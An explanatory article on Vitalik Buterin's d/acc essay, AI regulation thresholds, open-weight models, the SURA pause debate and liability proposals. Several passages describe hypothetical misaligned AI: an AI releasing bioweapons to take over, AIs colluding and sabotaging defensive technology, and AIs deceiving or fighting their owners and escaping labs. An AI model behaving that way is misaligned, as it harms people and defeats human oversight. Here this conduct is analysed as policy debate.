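# Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025): defensive technology, AI liability and a hardware "soft pause"

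## What is d/acc, and what progress did the essay report?

d/acc is a programme for deciding which technologies to speed up. The letters stand for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The aim is to build tools that make people easier to protect than to attack, without handing more power to a central authority. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, which is a blockchain: a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement with no central operator. Fortune (2023) described him as best known for creating Ethereum at 19, with an influence that now reaches well beyond cryptocurrency.

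Buterin set out the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto a month earlier had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, appeared on 5 January 2025. It reviews a year of work and then discusses the regulation of AI.

### Between full speed and a halt

Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. On a chart of life expectancy over the last century, the two world wars are dips in a long climb, and he concluded that even a decade's delay to technology in general would do great harm. He did not believe that the pursuit of profit alone would lead technology in good directions. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved so much because decades of worry about the climate drew in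 engineers and research money.

This put him at odds with e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", whose followers want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. He thought they had a point about slow drug approval, but he was much less comfortable with their enthusiasm for weapons, which seemed to him to require trusting that the dominant military power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. He also thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it was a new type of mind that could surpass the human mind and, in the worst case, kill everyone.

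He also did not want a trusted few to build dangerous technology on everyone's behalf. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The samples were small and drawn from his online followers, so they are poor evidence about the general public, but they help explain the emphasis on "decentralized" in the name. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomed the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension.

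By January 2025 Buterin had a year of projects to report, and had discussed d/acc at length in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He also had to answer the objection he found most compelling, from the AI safety community, that d/acc would arrive too late if superintelligence was only a few years off.

### What each part of the name is for

The 2025 essay explains d/acc by leaving out one part at a time. Without "defensive", it is e/acc with more builders. Buterin grants that this might keep any single faction from ruling the world, but argues that wherever attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking power as a protector and never giving it up. Humans as a whole would also have no defence against AIs more powerful than they are.

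Buterin also considers defensive technology run by a central power. His extreme example is a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. A milder, more familiar example is biotechnology that its makers shield from public scrutiny. He objects that central powers are often the source of the danger. He cites the Covid pandemic, which he says government-funded research may have started (this remains disputed), and the World Health Organization's taking years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne.

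The remaining variant keeps decentralized defence but drops acceleration, as advocates of economic degrowth would. Buterin thinks this would give up large benefits and could not last, because without totalitarian enforcement, whoever cheats gets ahead. He admits that restraint has worked in some cases, and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a success "so far".

Buterin argues that the link between defence and freedom predates computers. His 2023 essay contrasted the open Eurasian steppe with Switzerland, which can devolve so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The comparison is suggestive more than a tested law. He also conceded that sorting technologies into offensive and defensive will always be imperfect in borderline cases, since the same tool can play different roles over different spans of time. He divided defensive technology into four fields: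 physical infrastructure, biology, cyber-defence and info-defence. Cyber-defence covers cases where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of a digital wallet. Info-defence covers less clear cases, such as a misleading post.

### A pandemic in 2042

The 2025 essay includes a short story, set in 2042, that shows the fields working together. Wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media have already stopped two outbreaks early. A third spreads further, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. One day after scientists publish the virus's sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers detect the virus from a single breath or fifteen minutes of room air. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make are expected within weeks.

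Most people do nothing and trust the air filters. The main character, who has an immune condition, relies on an AI assistant on a personal device to choose safer venues. The assistant uses readings that thousands of people share under cryptographic protection. Two months later the disease is gone. About 60% of people followed the basic rule (mask on if the tester beeps, stay home after a positive test), which was enough because the filters had already cut transmission so much.

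An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Each layer of defence divides that number, so the layers' effects multiply. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, later offered rough divisors of 4 for better air, 3 for people learning immediately that they should quarantine, and 1.5 for a modest boost to the immune system of the airways. Together they divide infections per case by 18. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would instead infect about 0.8 on average, and the disease would die out.

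The figures are guesses, and they assume that the layers act independently and reach nearly everyone. If the air improvements cover only half of all transmission, their divisor falls from 4 to 1.6 and the total from 18 to about 7. Each case of the same disease then infects two people, so the outbreak grows. The 2042 scenario therefore depends at least as much on how widely people install the equipment as on whether anyone invents it.

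### The review of the year

The progress Buterin reported for 2024 was at a much earlier stage. He listed advances in open-source vaccines and a growing recognition that healthy indoor air matters. Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve it, was doing well. Prediction markets had a "breakout year". Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, had come into use in government ID and social media. For example, the holder of a digital passport can use one to prove citizenship of a country without revealing their identity. He also mentioned open-source imaging tools, with uses in medicine and brain-computer interfaces.

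The essay also reported on a one-day d/acc summit held on 14 November 2024 at Devcon (2024), the conference for Ethereum developers. Its themes ranged from "public epistemics" to longevity. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). He was most pleased that people from distant fields seemed to enjoy one another's work, which is some evidence of a coalition but no evidence yet that anyone is safer.

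The list as a whole is also a set of examples, not a measurement. Buterin gives no baseline and doesn't say how many buildings have better air or how many infections or frauds were prevented. He picked the examples from fields he was already promoting. Balvi, which funds open-source biodefence, had backed vaccine and air-quality projects like those on the list, and its volunteers reviewed the essay before publication. Later in the essay, Buterin writes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are still proprietary.

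Later accounts of some items are less encouraging than the list. The best one for clean air is Buterin's own from July 2025, when he still counted air filtering and ultraviolet disinfection among technologies "under development" and accepted that many such countermeasures looked unrealistic to deploy quickly. He described AI tools that protect their users from manipulation as "scattered pilots", giving the example of Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for suspicious links and rumours on the user's own phone.

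Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported on 6 December 2026 that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who paid whom. The foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, urged the app's users to withdraw their money but said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. An identity scheme would have the same problem only if it relied on the same system. But defensive tools often share components, and a flaw in one component can compromise many tools at once.

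### Surviving, thriving and paying for it

Buterin had come to think that the 2023 essay didn't connect its hopeful ideas to its defensive ones. So in 2025 he added an axis running from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the same research tends to help with both. Solar panels and batteries support clean growth and also keep a town running when the grid fails. Community Notes was made for a hostile setting, but its method resembles that of pol.is, a tool that helps a community find points of agreement. Other links are more speculative. For example, he suggested that work on viruses persisting in the body after Covid might be relevant to Alzheimer's disease and even ageing.

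Crypto communities are useful test beds for d/acc technologies that only work when groups use them, because they already value decentralization, try new tools early, and do things together with real stakes. Ethereum also needs secure hardware and formally verified code (code with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified), and both could be useful to the rest of the world.

d/acc projects are hard to fund. A company usually makes money from some point of control, such as a patent, a closed platform or a secret, and d/acc sets out to remove such points, which rules out many business models. That leaves public goods funding, which some people distrust as a cover for central planning or a reward for whatever sounds virtuous. Buterin had earlier worked on quadratic funding, in which a project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people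 giving $1 each would direct $10,000 to a project, while one person giving $100 would direct only $100. He reports that funding rounds turn into popularity contests, in which visible apps get funded and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing.

Deep funding, his newer attempt, starts from the observation that people are bad at global questions. In one well-known study, respondents offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore judge only whether project A or project B contributed more to some outcome C, and by how much, rather than what a project is worth to humanity. Their answers feed into a dependency graph, a map of which projects made which others possible, and credit flows back along it to the obscure software. Jurors see only a small random sample of the comparisons. Anyone may enter an AI model that fills in the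 rest, and the final result is the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. This saves a great deal of human effort but makes the result depend on the sample, so any bias the jurors share will carry through the models into the payments.

### Could these defences stop an AI takeover?

Buterin also offers d/acc as a long-term answer to hostile AI. He asks how an AI would take over the world and matches a defence to each route: cyber-defence if it hacks our computers, bio-defence if it creates a plague, info-defence if it persuades us to trust it or to distrust one another.

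He applied this argument in July 2025 to "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons in mid-2030 and almost everyone dies. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in this story while everybody else's defences stay about the same. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can surely fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. Constant genetic sequencing of the air would make it hard for a pandemic to spread unnoticed. He did not claim that humans would win such a war, but he argued that a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

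Buterin admitted that he was more optimistic than most specialists about defending against hacking. He argued that an attacker with exclusive use of a superhuman bug-finder will do well for a while, but once everyone has one, developers can run it before release and leave attackers little to find. His evidence, a trend line in bug rates drawn from an AI-generated survey, was thin. He also argued that if a vast number of superintelligent copies cannot produce code free of such flaws, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. He expected some bugs to survive, either because people struggle to specify what they want from a program or because nobody's safety depends on the code, but he thought neither reason applies to systems that keep people alive. His argument holds only if defenders get the bug-finders about as early as attackers do and then install the fixes.

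The harder question is who would run the defences. Buterin named three preconditions: local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack every defence at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to resist. To meet the third, he wanted people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the scenario, no one ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The best AIs are all misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and they work together. In a comment on the post, the researcher Abram Demski added that humans would ask these same AIs to build the protective technology, and the AIs could build it badly or not at all.

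Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought that sabotage would be hard to hide. Human experts could list the fifty most promising defences themselves and grow suspicious if the AI kept missing the good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicion would ever lead people to agree to act. An AI could fund plenty of worthy d/acc projects and neglect only those that would have stopped it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson both accept that defences would matter if a trustworthy AI were close behind the leader, but they differ on how likely that is and how close it must be. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lag would be fatal, while Davidson thought it tolerable because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to roll out. Buterin's earlier remarks partly support Kokotajlo's view. He told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay fixed, but if growth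 is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening. In 2023 he had called a balance among many superintelligent AIs "inherently unstable". His July 2025 argument depends on something close to that balance lasting at least long enough to install the filters.

### Supply chains and staying power

Some doubts about d/acc also have little to do with AI. One is that many technologies that look decentralized are decentralized only in their use, not in their manufacture. A solar panel lets a household make its own power, but only a large industry can make the panel, and anyone trying to build one from raw materials in a new country would soon run into a bottleneck in the supply chain.

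The best reply is that use still matters a lot. A supplier who cuts off a country's fuel can cause blackouts within weeks, whereas solar panels already on the roof keep working for decades. Buterin considered supply chains from the start, and in 2023 he listed tools for living at least partly without long international ones as a defensive technology in their own right. By July 2025 he expected a robot economy to make far more things locally, but that is a forecast, and the production of advanced chips is nowhere near local today.

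The other doubt is whether a culture of building only defensive things can outlive the people who now believe in it. Religions and markets have lasted for centuries, but most movements do not, and people tend to drop their principles when their incentives pull the other way. Ethereum is a small counterexample. Its community worried that too many of the computers running the network used one program, Prysm, so a single bug could do great damage. Buterin reported in 2023 that social pressure, with no law behind it, had brought Prysm's share down from above 70% to under 45%. He credited deliberate, coordinated effort and said the market would not have done this automatically. But the change took only a few years and involved people with money at stake in the same network. To last longer or spread more widely, d/acc will probably need incentives that work on people who have never heard of it,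 such as a funding system that pays for open defensive work or liability rules that make poor security expensive.

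## Why did Buterin turn to AI regulation, and where do open-weight models fit?

Buterin said little about law in his first account of d/acc, a 2023 essay. He appealed to people not to build risky kinds of superintelligence but proposed no way of slowing them down. Critics in the AI safety community replied that his approach would work only if there were plenty of time. If strong AI is half a century away, the world can concentrate on vaccines, air filters and secure software. But if human-level AI is about three years away, and superintelligence another three, those defences will not be ready. In that case, the critics argued, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work through regulation, which may anger powerful people. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his essay, and he answers it in the 2025 follow-up's discussion of regulation.

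Buterin asked what regulation he would support in the "least convenient world", where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence may be five years off. The phrase comes from a 2009 blog post by Scott Alexander, who recommended testing a view against the circumstances that suit it worst. Buterin did not adopt the critics' forecast as his own, and near the end of "d/acc: one year later" he wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty.

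### Timelines then and now

Counted from January 2025, that range runs from 2030 to 2075, and some observers now think superintelligence could arrive before 2030. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down. He said the same of AIs that could do all remote work or even overthrow governments, but added that possibly none of this would happen so soon. He gave no probabilities, so this is more a warning than a forecast, but it would leave much less time than the critics' estimate of around 2030.

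Buterin described two schools of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026). People in the first expect AI to be as big as the industrial revolution or the internet, but not yet to replace everything humans do. People in the second think superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Three years from that November is late 2029, almost exactly the date he had used for his least convenient world nearly two years earlier, when it was five years away.

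Buterin claimed only "medium confidence" in the post and thought anyone with more than that was "totally crazy". Part of it covers what he would do if he believed more strongly that superintelligence was imminent, so he apparently still doesn't hold that view himself. People in the first school ask why a small group in one country should control something so important to everyone's prosperity, while those in the second ask why anyone is still building it.

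### Rules that fit last year's AI

Even in the least convenient world, Buterin was wary of new rules, partly because they overfit. A machine-learning model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it fails on anything new. His example was SB-1047, a California bill that was the main American AI bill of 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release, and made them liable if they took too little care. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (to train further from an existing model). It also set a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training, which was 10²⁶ for a new model.

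Buterin thought the focus on training cost was already fragile by January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained its v3 model, which he considered state of the art, for a reported $6 million. OpenAI's o1 and similar models were also improving by computing for longer on each question, which shifts costs from training models to running them (inference).

The $6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's technical report multiplies 2.788 million hours on its chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it is far too low an estimate of the cost of developing such a model from nothing. But SB-1047 also counted only the computing used in training, at market prices, so the figure is roughly right for Buterin's purpose. It is about one-eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold.

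A defender of the bill could reply that a high threshold is meant to catch the first developer to reach a new and possibly dangerous capability, since getting there first is usually expensive. DeepSeek was catching up with models that other companies had already built. That is a fair defence of having a threshold, but it also means the rule covers a capability only until somebody learns to reproduce it cheaply.

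California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB-1047 in September 2024. One of his objections, close to Buterin's, was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It drops SB-1047's training-cost threshold but keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

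DeepSeek v3, the model that worried Buterin, would have fallen below both the European and Californian thresholds for training computation. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) used per token, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek v3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Both thresholds also exclude computation used for inference.

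A revenue test should age better because it does not depend on how developers build models, but it misses a capable lab that gives its models away and earns little. SB 53 addresses overfitting more directly by requiring a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. This requirement would have answered much of Buterin's complaint about SB-1047, provided that legislators act on the advice and yearly reviews are frequent enough.

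### Who escapes the rules

Buterin's other reason for caution is that he considers militaries the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence leads to doom. He argues that the last half-century of biosecurity shows they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes, and he saw military use of AI advancing quickly in Ukraine and Gaza. Yet a government that passes safety rules will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with that military.

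The EU's AI Act confirms the point about exemptions, since it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. A safety regulator would ask for much more than Anthropic did as a supplier, so it could expect at least as much resistance.

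The dispute is much weaker evidence that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe. The Pentagon wanted to use a private company's model, and private companies are also training the strongest systems. If an AI escapes control during development, it will probably do so at a company first. Buterin's November 2026 post is also mostly about companies. His point about exemptions still holds, because the leading developers may also supply the military. That point is one reason he later prefers a hardware limit, which would make exceptions harder.

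### A few lines on open models

The 2025 essay says very little about open-weight models, though Buterin often argues for openness elsewhere. Opponents of SB-1047 had called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, was probably below them. According to Meta, training the largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half of the bill's threshold. He later lists closed source among the harmful side effects that badly placed liability could have. He calls the problem of applying liability to open models manageable, partly because there is a "high chance" that the most powerful models will be closed anyway.

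So far he has been right. The strongest public models in December 2026 are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. Comparisons of public models also understate the gap, because the leading labs have stronger models they have not released.

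But a lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models is a weak basis for a policy. If rules apply in practice only to closed models, a capability they restrict will be available without restriction within the same year. The short lag also matters a great deal to anyone who hopes a careful lab can use its lead to make AI safe, which Buterin and Alexander argued about in autumn 2026.

### Alexander's case for a backup plan

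*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) starts from two plans. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades, during which people research how to make AI safe or work to extend the pause indefinitely. Alexander based it partly on plans by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". In the group's *AI 2040*, for example, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

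Plan C applies if nobody manages to stop the race. The leading companies, if they take alignment seriously (making AI pursue the goals people intend), agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasts, which might be two months or six. They spend that time on alignment research and release their AI just before the rivals overtake them. Waiting until the end lets them do the research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this a dangerous plan with many details to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better one if a global pause fails.

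He criticizes a strategy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He says its supporters demand that careful companies stop even if others race on, that their employees quit even if they work on safety, and that countries restrict AI whatever their rivals do. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought Plan A had little chance and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, but that they have now shifted too far. In his view, they are giving up the chance to carry out Plan C well for at most a tiny improvement in Plan A's odds.

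Whether a campaign for unilateral stopping improves humanity's overall chance of survival depends on how likely a careful lab is to succeed in a hurry, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and humanity survives 80% of the time if it does, while a well-prepared Plan C gives a 40% chance of survival if there is no pause. The overall chance of survival is 44%. If the campaign raises the chance of a pause to 15% but empties the careful labs, so that Plan C gives only 30%, the total falls to 37.5%. But if Plan C had only a 5% chance to begin with and the campaign lowers it to 2%, the total rises from 12.5% to 13.7%.

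Alexander's critics also dispute what stopping would do. Mowshowitz granted his strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and a large share of the good outcomes come from Plan C. But in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version. In Irving's version, a lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. A company can define such a pause around its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If Irving is right, a lab could try stopping without giving up Plan C for good, though it would lose some of its lead while waiting to see whether others followed.

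### Buterin's objection to the race

Buterin has admired Alexander since he was a teenager and counts him among his top five heroes, and much of *Contra Scott on SURA* uses Alexander's older writing to argue against his newer position. In the 2010s Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Buterin derives a moral rule from this work, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails that test. He compares it with a much cruder, openly jingoistic call for America to race ahead, and concludes that the two are much the same in practice. The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

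He also has a practical objection. As EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises it, several labs could each decide that they were the careful one, and might then treat a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. Competing to stay ahead would reward secrecy. The plan also assumes that a powerful system can be aligned and that the front-runner can keep control of it under pressure. This is a real weakness in a plan that depends on rivals agreeing to pause together when winning matters most.

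*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander said his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, but he sees no reason for the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

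Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger the better side creates. He imagines a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. Even after stopping the cartels, the government would have to decide whether to arrest the militia. In Alexander's examples, the better side can win without destroying what it is defending. Nobody has good evidence yet on how much a lab's care reduces the chance that its superintelligence kills everyone. Alexander's examples are closer if care reduces it greatly, and Pace's is closer if it makes little difference.

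### Should powerful weights be public?

Buterin's post also defends open-weight labs, in China and elsewhere. Some people call these labs "distillation attackers" for allegedly training their models on the outputs of American ones, an insult he has trouble taking seriously. According to EconoTimes' summary, he argues that wide access has defensive and political value when countries and institutions would otherwise depend on a few firms. He adds that the big labs' plans for sharing the gains from AI concentrate on their own countries and include no enforceable way to share them with the rest of the world. This is a strong argument for people in his first school of thought, who expect AI to be another industrial revolution.

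It is much weaker for people in the second school. The best safety argument against releasing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off an account or withdraw the model when it discovers a dangerous ability. Once the weights are public, the company can do none of this, and anyone with the hardware can train the safeguards away. In 2025 Buterin himself described the need for this fine-tuning as only "some speed-bump".

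In early December 2026, US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and Amazon, Apple, Google and other companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *AI #197* by warning that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for. He thought some of these could have terrifying consequences, especially without the large lead he believes closed American models have. Such a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before everyone has the same tools.

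This is also a d/acc argument, because if the aim is to favour defence, the right time to publish a model depends on whether defences against its worst uses are already in place. Open weights that trail the frontier by several months can serve many of Buterin's political purposes and still give defenders time to prepare. How much the delay helps depends on the field, since a software company can ship a fix in days but refitting a city's ventilation takes years.

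## Would liability rules make AI safer?

Liability rules let courts make people pay for the damage they cause. They were the first of Buterin's two proposals for a world in which superintelligence may be only a few years away, and he liked them because they are general. They need no threshold for training cost or model size, so they should become outdated more slowly than a bill like SB-1047. He noted that libertarian-leaning economists often favour liability for its generality too.

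The relevant law is tort law, which covers most harm that people do to one another outside a contract. It usually applies a negligence standard, so a victim must prove that the defendant took too little care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm even if it was careful. The hope in either case is that a company facing the cost of its accidents will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without officials having to specify the precautions in advance.

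Whether liability rules make AI safer depends largely on who pays. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the least expense. With AI, this party varies with the harm. A user can decline to give an AI a reckless task, but only the developer can change how the AI was trained.

### Users, deployers and developers

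Buterin thinks liability on users creates the best incentives, because users decide exactly what an AI does, while the link between a model's development and its eventual use is often unclear. People who must pay for an AI's mistakes have a reason to choose one that keeps checking what they want over one that acts alone. He calls the first kind "mecha suits for the human mind", after the piloted robots of science fiction. Unlike a self-sustaining artificial mind, which might do something catastrophic on its own, such a tool would do so only if its user wanted it to.

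Buterin also wants liability to fall close to the user, because a developer liable for everything its customers did would have good reason to watch them, demand identity documents, keep its model secret and refuse service to whole regions.

Deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it, still have a lot of influence over safety. A deployer can limit which accounts an AI agent can access and shut it down when it misbehaves. Buterin thinks it is reasonable to hold both liable, under a principle he calls a "tax" on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it (he suggests 20%, as an illustration) for society's purposes. For example, a company running a model on its own servers might have to block requests for help with bioweapons, while a programmer who publishes a tool and cannot recall it would not have to build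 in a back door.

Under this principle, giving up control avoids the tax. Buterin would probably see that as a benefit in most cases, since d/acc aims to spread power. But deciding to publish is also an exercise of control, and lawmakers could require testing before publication without requiring continued control afterwards.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Suppose an AI user has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so removing the risk is worth up to that much. But a user with $100 million in assets cannot lose more than $100 million, so their expected payout is only $10,000 a year. If removing the risk costs $20,000 a year, a user who thinks only about money will leave it in place.

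Buterin replies that some users are too small to sue but the average customer of an AI developer is not, so developers still have to offer products that won't expose their customers to large claims. This incentive works well for ordinary accidents. A firm that uses AI to process invoices can pay for a $5 million mistake, and it will want evidence from its supplier that such mistakes are rare.

It works much less well for rare and very large harms. The user with $100 million is richer than most customers, but bears only 1% of the expected harm. Having more customers doesn't change that share. Ten thousand such users would together cause an expected $10 billion of harm a year and expect to pay $100 million. Averaging also obscures the customers who matter most, since a terrorist does not choose an AI for its low legal risk. Buterin accepts the objection and concludes that somebody in the chain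 with enough money must also be liable.

### Making companies pay for near misses

No developer could pay for the worst cases, and after an irreversible catastrophe there may be no court to sue it in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has done the most to adapt liability to this problem. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would be impossible. He explained in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) that ordinary damages fail once the harm exceeds what a company can pay.

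Weil's solution is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) in smaller accidents. Suppose a flaw in an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 trillion in harm, an expected cost of $100 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance each year of causing a survivable accident. If a court added $10 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer would face an extra expected cost of $100 million a year, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe.

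He would combine this with strict liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. The framework he presented at Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) also includes compulsory insurance, with required coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that there is money to compensate victims who win their cases. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) makes similar recommendations but limits strict liability to some AI harms, and would ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

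Courts are unlikely to award such sums under current US law. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil acknowledges that they are reluctant to go far beyond the victim's actual loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times that loss would be constitutional. If the survivable accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's approach would require $10 billion, a thousand times the loss. He replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, as he argues is the case here. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the right award would be $1 trillion.

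The economist Robin Hanson avoids this estimate by fixing a formula in advance. He is less worried than many about "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that its owners lose control of it, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. Hanson, in *Foom Liability* (2023), reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. He proposes strict liability with damages of

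D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a multiplier above 1, and N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, underwent a great change in values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property, or that its owners monitored it negligently. If M is $10 million and F is 2, an accident that does $5 million of damage costs the owner $15 million when none of these conditions contributed, and $3.84 billion when all eight did.

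Hanson would require insurance wherever the damages might exceed the owner's wealth. A reply also titled *Foom Liability* suggests that the most ambitious labs should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought Hanson's rule amounted to a near-total ban on human-level AI, but on reflection preferred it to any likely pause, partly because whoever would have to pay has better incentives than a politician to study the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about foom, thought the rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

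Both schemes share a weakness, which Weil conceded in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Companies might prevent the accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a lab could fix the security hole that let its agents escape without finding out why they keep trying to escape. Weil would therefore set punitive damages highest for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but to apply it a court would need to understand the causes of AI misbehaviour better than researchers now do. And if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, there will have been no earlier near miss for which either scheme could charge anyone.

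For these reasons, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. His case is good for accidents that happen often enough for companies and insurers to learn from them. For catastrophes, the gap-filler view is more convincing, since a regulator can stop a dangerous test before it starts. Neither approach does much about militaries, which Buterin admits are beyond the reach of liability.

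### Who can a victim sue over an open-weight model?

Before an open-weight model causes harm, a company may have trained it, a stranger fine-tuned it, a cloud provider rented out the machines, and somebody else given it a task. A business that sells access to the model is a deployer like any other. But if an anonymous person runs it on private hardware, the original developer may be the only party the victim can identify and collect money from.

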